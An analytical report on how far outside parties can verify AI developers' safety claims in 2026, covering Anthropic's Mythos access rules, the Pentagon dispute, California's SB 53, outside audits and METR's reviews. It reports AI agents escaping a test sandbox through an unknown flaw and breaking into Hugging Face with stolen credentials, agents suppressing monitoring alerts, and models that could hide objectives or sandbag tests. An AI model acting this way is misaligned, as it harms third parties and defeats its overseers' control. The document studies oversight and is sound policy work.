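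Anthropic generally requires members of the cyber programme to let it retain their data for safety monitoring, but eligible customers who already had zero retention can keep that arrangement for Mythos 5.2. The company cannot search those customers' past requests for attacks spread over many requests. Once customers hold the monitoring data themselves under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, they will by default also do any human review, so a dishonest customer would be reviewing evidence of its own misuse.

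Anthropic's verification programmes apply to customers, not to its employees. The system card's examples of internal use include a product engineer changing two coding tools, so staff did not use Mythos 5 only for security work. The company has since promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own capabilities research. An auditor could see from access logs which employees used a model and when, but would need judgement to classify their work as capabilities research or safety testing.

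### The dispute with the defence department

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, first signed a contract with Anthropic in 2024. According to ASIS International's *Legal Report*, the main limits in the 2025 renewal barred the department from using the technology to create fully autonomous lethal weapons or systems for mass domestic surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo on the terms of all the department's AI contracts. The department then demanded to use Claude for "all lawful purposes".

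Press accounts describe the weapons limit in different ways. Built In referred to weapons that fire without human assistance, while a commentary in Fortune (2026) referred to a human making the final decisions of life or death. If a soldier launches a drone that later picks its own target, a human has assisted but has not made the final decision. Without the exact wording of the contract, outsiders cannot tell whether it allowed such a drone.

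The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reported that the department objected to any limits imposed by a private contractor during talks over a $200 million contract. The Fortune commentary made the best argument for the department's position, which is that federal law already prohibits mass surveillance of citizens and department policy already restricts autonomous weapons, so Anthropic was demanding a veto over matters the law had settled. Anthropic has argued that current models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. A contract can also restrict more than the law does. For example, an agency may not need a warrant to buy people's location records from a data broker, and it could use a model to analyse millions of them. The department can also rewrite its own weapons policy without asking a supplier.

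When the talks failed, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 5 March that the department's actual letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of defence contracts. Anthropic sued. Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in northern California, temporarily blocked the designation in March and ruled for Anthropic in August on free speech, due process and administrative law, according to MeriTalk. Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* reported that she found the department had acted to retaliate against a critic, not because it had evidence that Anthropic could sabotage its model.

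The ruling did not oblige the department to accept Anthropic's limits. Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its AI supplier. On 28 August, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal, and that Anthropic was fighting a separate designation, made under another law, in the appeals court in Washington.

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified use at the end of February, just as Anthropic's talks collapsed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected two principles already in the department's law and policy: a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. OpenAI also said it would run the models from the cloud with its own safeguards and keep employees with security clearances involved. If the limits only repeat existing law and policy, they may loosen when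 the policy does. The cleared employees could matter more, because they might see how the department uses the models.

### Who could see a breach on a classified network

A developer can normally watch for misuse because customers' requests pass through its servers. Classified networks are separate from the public internet, so requests there would not ordinarily reach the developer's monitoring systems. More access would help the developer detect a breach, but would also give the department more reason to worry about interference.

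Individual requests may not show a breach either. Mass surveillance can consist of a million requests, each for a summary of one person's movements and each resembling ordinary intelligence work. Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on what happens after the model produces its answer. A list of targets looks the same whether an officer studies it for an hour or a computer passes it straight to a drone. Training the model to refuse certain requests would therefore not enforce either limit. A rule that a human must approve each strike would still leave room to dispute what counts as approval, since an officer who approved 200 targets in an hour would have an average of 18 seconds for each.

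The department has the best evidence, including usage logs, weapon designs and orders, but it is also the party that promised to respect the limits. Its staff may know only their own part of an operation. Cleared employees of the developer or another contractor may see a breach, but they could go to prison for giving classified details to a journalist. US law lets them report a breach to inspectors general, who investigate departments from within, and to the intelligence committees of Congress. They can only report a breach they recognise, however, and someone who has never read the contract may not know that a lawful operation violates it.

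An inspector general is the most realistic routine check, because they can demand classified records and interview staff. But the defence secretary can stop an investigation into certain sensitive matters on national security grounds, and Congress must then be notified. The president can also dismiss inspectors general, as Trump dismissed the defence department's in January 2025.

Congress can hold closed hearings and control funding, but it depends heavily on what the department tells it. A committee with access to the logs would not need the department's assurance that a human is involved in any targeting decision made with AI. When Senator Jacky Rosen asked Hegseth at a 2026 Senate hearing whether he could guarantee this, he turned to attacking Amodei and the company's refusal to accept the department's terms, according to techyes' *Anthropic* (2026).

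Anthropic could keep every promise it made about military use, and a customer could still use Claude for surveillance without the public knowing. Similarly, a vetted security firm with access to Mythos could lie about whose systems it is testing. A developer can promise what it will permit and how it will respond to breaches it discovers, but it cannot promise how its customers will behave.

### Grades for access and military use

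An auditor could check the vetting files and the accounts with lifted safeguards, so claims about those belong in grade 2. Checking that nobody else has access, or that no customer misuses that access, would require complete records, so those claims fall to grade 3. Cleared investigators could examine a particular military system, but a claim about all classified use belongs in grade 3 at best. A claim falls to grade 4 when "mass" or "fully autonomous" is too vague to settle a case.

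| Claim | Grade in December 2026 | Grade with methods in development |
|---|---|---|
| Fable redirects a particular forbidden request | 1 | 1 |
| No technique gets past Fable's safeguards | 3 | 3 |
| Fable has no hidden restrictions on its answers | 3 | 2, if testers can compare it with an unrestricted copy |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share the same weights | 2 | 2, with attestation to strengthen the evidence |
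| Anthropic vetted each approved Mythos customer under its rules | 2 | 2 |
| Nobody else can use Mythos, by private exception or unauthorised access | 3 | 3 |
| Approved customers use Mythos only for permitted work | 3 | 3 |
| Anthropic monitors Mythos customers, apart from the stated exceptions | 2 | 2 |
| Employees follow Anthropic's limits on internal use | 2 for access; 3 for purpose | 2 for access; 3 for purpose |
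| A defence contract contains the stated limits | 2 | 2 |
| A named classified system respects the limits | 2, for cleared investigators | 2, for cleared investigators |
| No classified use anywhere breaks the limits | 3; 4 where the terms are vague | 3; 4 where the terms are vague |

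## Following a published safety framework under California law

Most of the promises described so far bind a developer through a contract, or only through its reputation. Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has also required the largest developers to follow their own safety frameworks. Each company still decides most of what its framework promises, but it can now face a penalty for breaking those promises.

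### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025. It applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary. Engineers often estimate the operations in a training run as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By that rule, a model with 500 billion parameters reaches the threshold after about 33 trillion tokens:

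6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.3 × 10¹³) ≈ 10²⁶.

Developers of closed models rarely publish either figure, so outsiders usually have to guess whether the law covers a particular model. A developer could drop below the threshold by training an equally capable model with less computing power.

The main duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million:

- They must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, in the words of the California Legislature (2025). It has to describe how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, chooses safeguards, and manages the risk from models it uses only internally.
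- With each new frontier model they must publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk.
- They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.
- They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how well they follow their framework. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

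A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must be of a kind the law lists, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which depend on how severe the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million each. That maximum is 0.2% of the revenue at which the law classifies a company as a large developer. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

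Public access is more limited. Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must keep the unredacted versions for five years. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. If a developer says nothing about an incident, the public cannot tell whether the state knows of it.

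*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing the law, explains the reasoning behind this design. Legislators risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. California therefore trusts companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it. Government bodies are supposed to verify what the companies tell them. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

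So far California has relied more on trust than on verification. SB 53 does not require an outside audit, and an office that receives a company's summary of its own tests cannot rerun them. Singer and colleagues want the state to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also treat the level of detail in frameworks as an open question, which became important within weeks of the law taking effect.

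### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework. In the model's system card, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached this threshold, but as a precaution was treating it as High. The framework bars OpenAI from releasing a High model until safeguards are in place. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI listed safety training, automated monitoring, vetted access to advanced capabilities and enforcement against abusers as its safeguards.

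These measures mostly deal with people who misuse a model. The framework also describes safeguards against a model that itself deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and had therefore broken SB 53. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report it published with the model.

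| | Midas Project | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| When the framework requires the extra safeguards | When a model is High in cybersecurity | When high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy |
| Whether GPT-5.3-Codex met the condition | Yes, because OpenAI treated it as High | No, because OpenAI judged that it lacked such autonomy |
| What an outsider needs to check this | The published system card | OpenAI's test results, and a definition of long-range autonomy |

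Long-range autonomy is the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI had no definitive test for it and relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts. Its reading may well be the one intended when the framework was written, since a model that cannot work alone for long has less opportunity to cause harm. But OpenAI published the explanation with the model, when it already knew which reading would allow the release. A company that wants credit for following a rule should settle what the rule means before it has a product ready to release.

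No official finding on the allegation had become public by early December 2026. The Attorney General could in principle demand the test results and ask a court to choose between the readings. Until a court rules, OpenAI can keep acting on its own reading of its promise.

### Four claims inside a framework

A developer that promises to follow its framework makes at least four claims. The first is that the framework exists, which anyone can confirm by reading it. The second and third are that the developer ran the tests the framework calls for and had safeguards in place when the framework required them. An auditor could check both with access to test logs and deployed systems. The fourth is that the remaining risk is acceptable.

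The Midas Project's allegation concerned the claim about safeguards. Whether an auditor could have settled it depends on how the developer words the condition. Here are four invented versions, from the most precise to the vaguest:

1. "We apply these safeguards to every model that we rate High in cybersecurity." The rating is public, so an auditor only has to inspect the safeguards.
2. "We apply them to every High model that completes at least half of a named set of eight-hour tasks without help." The auditor also has to rerun the tasks.
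3. "We apply them to every High model with long-range autonomy." The auditor can confirm that somebody at the company considered the question, but has no standard for judging the answer.
4. "We apply appropriate safeguards where the risk warrants them." No evidence could show that the developer broke this.

The safeguards could be identical in all four versions, and an engineer could find out in an afternoon whether they were switched on. In the third and fourth versions, this check would not show whether the developer had kept its promise.

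SB 53 gives companies a reason to prefer vaguer frameworks. The state can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, so each precise commitment adds legal risk. A company with an ambiguous framework can also argue more easily that a disputed statement about compliance was reasonable and made in good faith. If California wants frameworks that a court can apply, it will probably have to specify how detailed they must be, because companies will otherwise learn to include less detail.

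The fourth claim would be hard to verify even if it were precise. Suppose a developer promised that its model had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. If the true chance were 1 in 100, a year without a catastrophe would still be 99% likely, so such a year would be little evidence that the promised figure was right. People who agreed on the number could also disagree about whether the developer was entitled to impose that risk on others.

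### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran an internal test of how well its models could hack. To measure their full ability, it switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, whose only route towards the internet was an internal service that fetched software packages.

The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models then moved through the company's research network to a computer with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke into its systems, partly with stolen credentials. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days and involved some 700 agents, according to the state's later complaint. Hugging Face found that the agents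 had accessed five customer datasets.

Hugging Face stopped the attack itself and disclosed it on 16 July, before anyone had publicly connected it with OpenAI. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days afterwards. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. A company may promise monitoring in its framework, and sincerely believe the monitoring works, but still learn of an attack from the victim.

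It is doubtful whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report any of this. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through the law's four categories of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury, which nobody suffered. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, and it has several conditions:

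- The model must use deceptive techniques against the developer. OpenAI's models got around its restrictions, but Arnold and Llerena noted that public accounts did not establish whether they tried to hide this.
- It must do so outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, which probably goes too far. OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking inside a sandbox, not an escape followed by an attack on another company.
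- The incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena thought this the hardest condition to meet, given the limited damage. On the other side, an unsupervised cyberattack by a model that has evaded its developer's control resembles two of the kinds of incident in the law's own definition of catastrophic risk. What was missing was the scale.

All the conditions must hold at once, and a developer often cannot know whether they do until it has investigated. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are meant to produce that information. They propose that companies report unexpected events and safety failures even when nobody was hurt, and that officials have the power to demand details. The current law requires a report to include little more than a date and a short summary.

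OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. One expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors.

### The lawsuits

On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the complaint also cites a new state law that prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI called the suit completely without merit.

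Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI the next day and sued it on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and of misleading the public. According to press accounts of the complaint, the legal grounds are public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. None of those accounts mentions a claim under SB 53, although only Bonta can bring one.

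Suing under the Unfair Competition Law makes sense if the framework's wording would be hard to enforce, because the state can win by showing that OpenAI's statements about safety were deceptive, without first proving which safeguards the framework required. The fines are smaller, at $2,500 per violation, so one defendant would have to commit 400 violations to face the equivalent of a single maximum penalty under SB 53. But the state is also asking for court orders that would change how OpenAI operates and make it give up profits from the alleged violations.

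The investigation has already produced evidence that the public did not have. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The two figures may not count incidents in the same way, but someone who relied on OpenAI's publications would still have had a very incomplete picture. The state's information is also incomplete. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the state's complaint that OpenAI answered the subpoena mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

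The complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That is closer to the deception SB 53 describes than anything publicly known about the Hugging Face attack in July. OpenAI responded by pointing to its technical reports and stronger safeguards since July, and said the state was singling it out for a problem every major developer has identified.

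That is partly fair. When KQED covered the attack in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed containment failures. Their rivals may have had none, failed to notice them, or chosen not to disclose them. A developer that publishes its failures gives regulators and plaintiffs material to use against it, so companies have an incentive to stay quiet when a reporting rule leaves most incidents to their discretion.

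The European Union supervises developers more closely than California does. Its AI Act sets duties for providers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice completed in July 2025. Signatories write a safety framework, as in California, but also send it to the European Commission's AI Office with a report on each model, and the code generally calls for independent evaluation. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not anyone is injured, so the code's reporting rules would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face more easily than SB 53 does. The Commission can request documents, evaluate models itself and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Much of the detail goes only to the AI Office, so the European public has to trust the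 regulator's assessment of it.

### What tests of behaviour can establish

OpenAI left the disputed safeguards off GPT-5.3-Codex because its tests had not shown long-range autonomy. Those safeguards were meant partly for models that hide their abilities, and such a model might deliberately do badly on an autonomy test. There is no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex did so, but using a test to decide whether a model needs these safeguards works only if the model is not gaming the test.

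Seth and Sankarapu argue more generally that testers can show a model has an ability by watching it perform, and can measure bias or robustness on chosen inputs. But testers cannot show in the same way that a model has no hidden objective (a goal it pursues but does not reveal under testing), because a model that hides one well would also pass the tests.

A small calculation shows how much depends on how well the model hides. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that such a model would give itself away in 1% of tests, independently each time. It would pass 300 tests with a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. After 300 clean results, the chance of a hidden objective is

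(0.10 × 0.05) ÷ (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.05) ≈ 0.6%.

If the model detects every test and never misbehaves during one, the chance stays at 10% whether testers run 300 tests or 3 million. Testers who see only clean results cannot tell which of these situations they are in.

Seth and Sankarapu rank the access an evaluator can have on five levels, a scale they take from earlier work on audits:

1. Behavioural: the evaluator sends prompts and studies the answers.
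2. Outside-the-box: the evaluator also reads documents, such as system cards and descriptions of the training data.
3. Grey-box: the evaluator sees some of the model's internals, such as its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt.
4. White-box: the evaluator gets the full weights, the training data and the training process.
5. State-embedded: a government body uses its legal authority to look inside.

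They then compared the access that each of 21 laws, standards and voluntary frameworks seems to assume with the access outside evaluators routinely get, and called the difference the "audit gap". A green rating means that evaluators can already verify the claims, amber that special access arrangements could close the gap, and red that the necessary access does not exist at scale. Their table has 16 amber entries and three red ones, including SB 53. The European code is amber because it relies on tests of behaviour. Singapore's AI Verify, which mostly covers narrow, testable properties, is part green and part amber, and a United Nations resolution has no rating.

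Seth and Sankarapu's inventory is less reliable than the argument behind it. They checked only four of its 21 entries against the primary legal text. SB 53 was one of the four, yet they wrongly say it has no civil penalties. They list it as accepting tests and documents, the two lowest levels of access, and rate it red because they think it implicitly requires developers to rule out hidden objectives. The law requires developers to describe and summarise how they assess catastrophic risk, which a company can do honestly while admitting that it cannot rule out such objectives. The gap they identify matters for readers who take a published framework as proof that a model is safe, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to provide that proof.

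### Safety cases and a look inside the model

One reply is that regulators in other industries manage without certainty. An aircraft maker presents a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AI developers could do the same by combining many tests with limits on what a model may do. Seth and Sankarapu accept this for narrow properties, but answer that engineers know fairly well how aircraft fail and that physics limits the conditions an aircraft will meet, whereas nobody has comparable limits for frontier AI.

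In another kind of safety case, the developer assumes the model may be hostile and argues that the surrounding controls would contain it anyway. This replaces a claim about hidden objectives with claims about networks, permissions and monitoring, which an auditor can test. For a regulator, this seems more useful than Seth and Sankarapu allow when they say only that the two approaches address different questions. But the Hugging Face attack shows that such controls can fail, because OpenAI's sandbox had a flaw nobody knew about. An outside tester might have questioned the package service, or might have missed the flaw as well.

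The other main reply is to look inside the model. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to recognise, for example, when the model is being deceptive. In one study that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. In another, teams with interpretability tools were better at uncovering a model's hidden objective than a team without access to the data.

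These results are encouraging, but false alarms become a problem when deception is rare. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, a million answers contain 100 deceptive ones. The probe would catch about 97 of them and also flag about 10,000 honest answers, so only about one alarm in 100 would be real. A probe also detects only the kind of deception its training examples represent. A developer could also train a model to evade it.

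Seth and Sankarapu therefore propose combining three kinds of evidence: whether a probe predicts the behaviour in question, whether altering the relevant activations changes that behaviour, and how the model differs before and after safety training. An independent verifier would repeat the work inside a trusted execution environment and publish the result even if it failed. They think parts of this are feasible today for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full procedure is not feasible for models above about 400 billion. If the three kinds of evidence agreed, a verifier would have good grounds for a specific claim, such as that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. The verifier still could not establish that a model has no hidden objective, because the method requires knowing which objective to look for.

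### Grading the framework claims

A developer's claims about tests and safeguards are grade 2 if it has defined its terms, but grade 4 if they depend on a condition that only the developer can interpret, even if an auditor sees every record. A developer's claim that it reported every incident the law covers is grade 3, because the state cannot easily confirm that the list is complete.

| Claim | Grade in December 2026 | Grade with methods in development |
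|---|---|---|
| The developer has published a framework | 1 | 1 |
| A particular model exceeds the law's computing threshold | 2 | 2 |
| The developer ran the tests it reports | 2 | 1, with attested tests in a public log |
| A precisely described safeguard was in place at release | 2 | 2 |
| Safeguards were in place wherever an undefined condition required them | 4 | 2, if the developer defines the condition |
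| The developer reported every incident the law covers | 3 | 3 |
| The model has no hidden objective | 4 | 4, with partial evidence from the model's internals |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | 4 | 4 |

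## The 2026 promises to admit outside auditors and evaluators

SB 53 does not require developers to let outsiders check their tests and safeguards, but in the autumn of 2026 the largest American developers promised to do so. Many of their other promises depend on this one, because outsiders cannot test grade 2 claims without such access.

### From the September pledges to the December deadlines

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow the improvement of AI models. So that outsiders could confirm a slowdown, he proposed that every frontier developer admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. They would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models, according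 to the passage reproduced in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). Amodei suggested METR for the role, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, and committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI that day, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (listed later as SpaceX) signed the White House accord. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, adopt internal controls, bring in outside assessors, and have an independent board committee review progress. As Duball described them, the terms for outside assessment were broad.

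The accord set no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force, and the White House published them that evening, Stan reported:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

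The companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish. They promised only to aim for the board meeting, so a company that doesn't hold one in January has not clearly broken its promise.

OpenAI may have met the December deadline six weeks early. In November it signed agreements with four outside assessors and said they fulfilled the accord, a claim Mowshowitz finds plausible. Whether they do depends on what counts as an auditor. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the accord covers "auditors or evaluators", while the December list mentions only an auditor. This difference could matter because an evaluator may study one question about a model's behaviour without checking the company against a standard.

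### Hiring an auditor and getting a good audit

On 1 January anyone will be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor, because the company can name the firm and the firm can confirm it. It will be much harder to tell whether the auditor is independent and the audit thorough. A developer could truthfully say it had hired an external auditor whether it paid a firm for two weeks to confirm that staff had completed a safety course or gave a team six months with its training logs.

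Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected in November that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could therefore assess controls it had helped design, or agree to a scope that left out the main risks, and customers might mistake its favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial ties before they start, use defined criteria and submit to independent quality review. She is right about these gaps, although stricter rules would probably bring business to Schellman, the firm she runs, which sells accredited assessments of this kind.

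A company that pays for its own audit can also choose the firm it expects to be lenient, and a firm that writes a harsh report may lose that client and put off others. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the accountants who audit American listed companies. The nonprofit would set standards with the government's approval and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

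Some evaluators avoid the problem by refusing fees. METR took no payment for its work inside Anthropic, although it accepted free use of the models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But an unpaid evaluator still needs the company's permission to come back. METR has been unusually frank about how this dependence affects its work. It wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that it relies on good working relationships with the companies. It let each company withdraw silently, for any reason, until that company approved the use of its information. It had a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment.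 METR stands by its conclusions, and its candour is a reason to trust them, but readers cannot judge the claims it left out.

Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Accountants with such ties would probably have to step aside. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but Gyges points out that a bank cannot remove its supervisors, while Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time.

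Working alongside employees can also weaken an auditor's independence. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes the law professor Lilian Edwards calling the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, expects auditors who go to staff drinks on Fridays to find it hard to criticise their new friends. But he also says that auditors primarily need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. Auditors who avoid staff to stay independent will miss much of what the staff know. Companies can reduce the danger, but not remove it, by admitting several organisations and regularly replacing individual evaluators.

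### Four levels of assurance

The reader of an audit needs to know how much the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit covers | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information that the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best of current practice; recommended for frontier AI generally |
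| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | Risks across the company as well | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions about the company | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Evidence strong enough to rule out material deception | The same full range | Not yet feasible |

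To see how the levels differ, suppose a company claims that an automated monitor watches every AI agent its staff use. At AAL-1, an auditor might run the monitor on transcripts from the company and see what it catches. At AAL-2, the auditor might also read the internal list of agents and ask engineers whether the monitor misses any. An AAL-3 auditor would check that list directly against the company's computer systems. An AAL-4 auditor would have to find an unmonitored group of machines even if managers had gone to great lengths to hide it.

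AAL-4 is out of reach largely because an auditor would have to know that the records are genuine and complete. The methods that could establish this, such as replaying training runs, attesting the software on every machine and accounting for every chip, do not yet work for a whole frontier developer. AAL-3 also needs far more people than auditors have. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs the same range of expertise as the development team, because it cannot audit a role that none of its members understands. When information is so sensitive that a company will not let an auditor take it away, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing it to a few members of the audit team on site or having an AI system summarise it. They want companies and auditors to test methods for the upper two levels now, before anyone needs them.

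The paper's many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of the organisations that OpenAI later admitted. So people who stood to do the audits helped design the scale, though they put even the best existing work in their field at the lowest level.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR had been checking Anthropic's claims for about a year before it got employee-like access. In these reviews, Anthropic wrote a report arguing that some risk was low, and METR judged the argument using material the public could not see. For the first review, in October 2025, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. METR acknowledged that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

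In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work, and found that the report generally presented the evidence clearly (METR, 2026). Anthropic also gave METR the unredacted version, so METR could judge whether each redaction was justified.

METR's May review (2026) is the most instructive. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Most of its autonomy tests had become too easy for its models, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, as METR explained in an updated version of the review. METR thought the survey was too small and too coarsely worded to be much evidence about the overall risk. Even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 at random and all of them had said that the model could not replace a junior researcher, up to about 17% of their colleagues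 might have disagreed. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It recommended larger surveys with more detailed answers, and other evidence that would give earlier warning.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months without any report of the model automating a major field. It would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. A customer who heard only that METR had endorsed the conclusion would have missed the criticism, which was more useful for judging how far to trust Anthropic's next report. METR expected Anthropic to revise the published version in response to the criticism.

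In its pilot at the four companies, which covered February and March, METR did more than check a developer's own argument. It tested the companies' most capable internal models and assessed whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they keep running without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but that they could not make it highly robust.

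### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees received company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also engaged SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and Accenture, a consulting firm, and it was in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic said evaluators should not own equity in the company they evaluate.

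METR published its first findings from this work on 5 November. It had set out to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which matters because a company whose models build their successors may advance faster than anyone can check. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, starting on 12 August, a month before Amodei's pledge. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use.

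METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR. On Anthropic's combined index of test scores, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. That could mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than its rivals do. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

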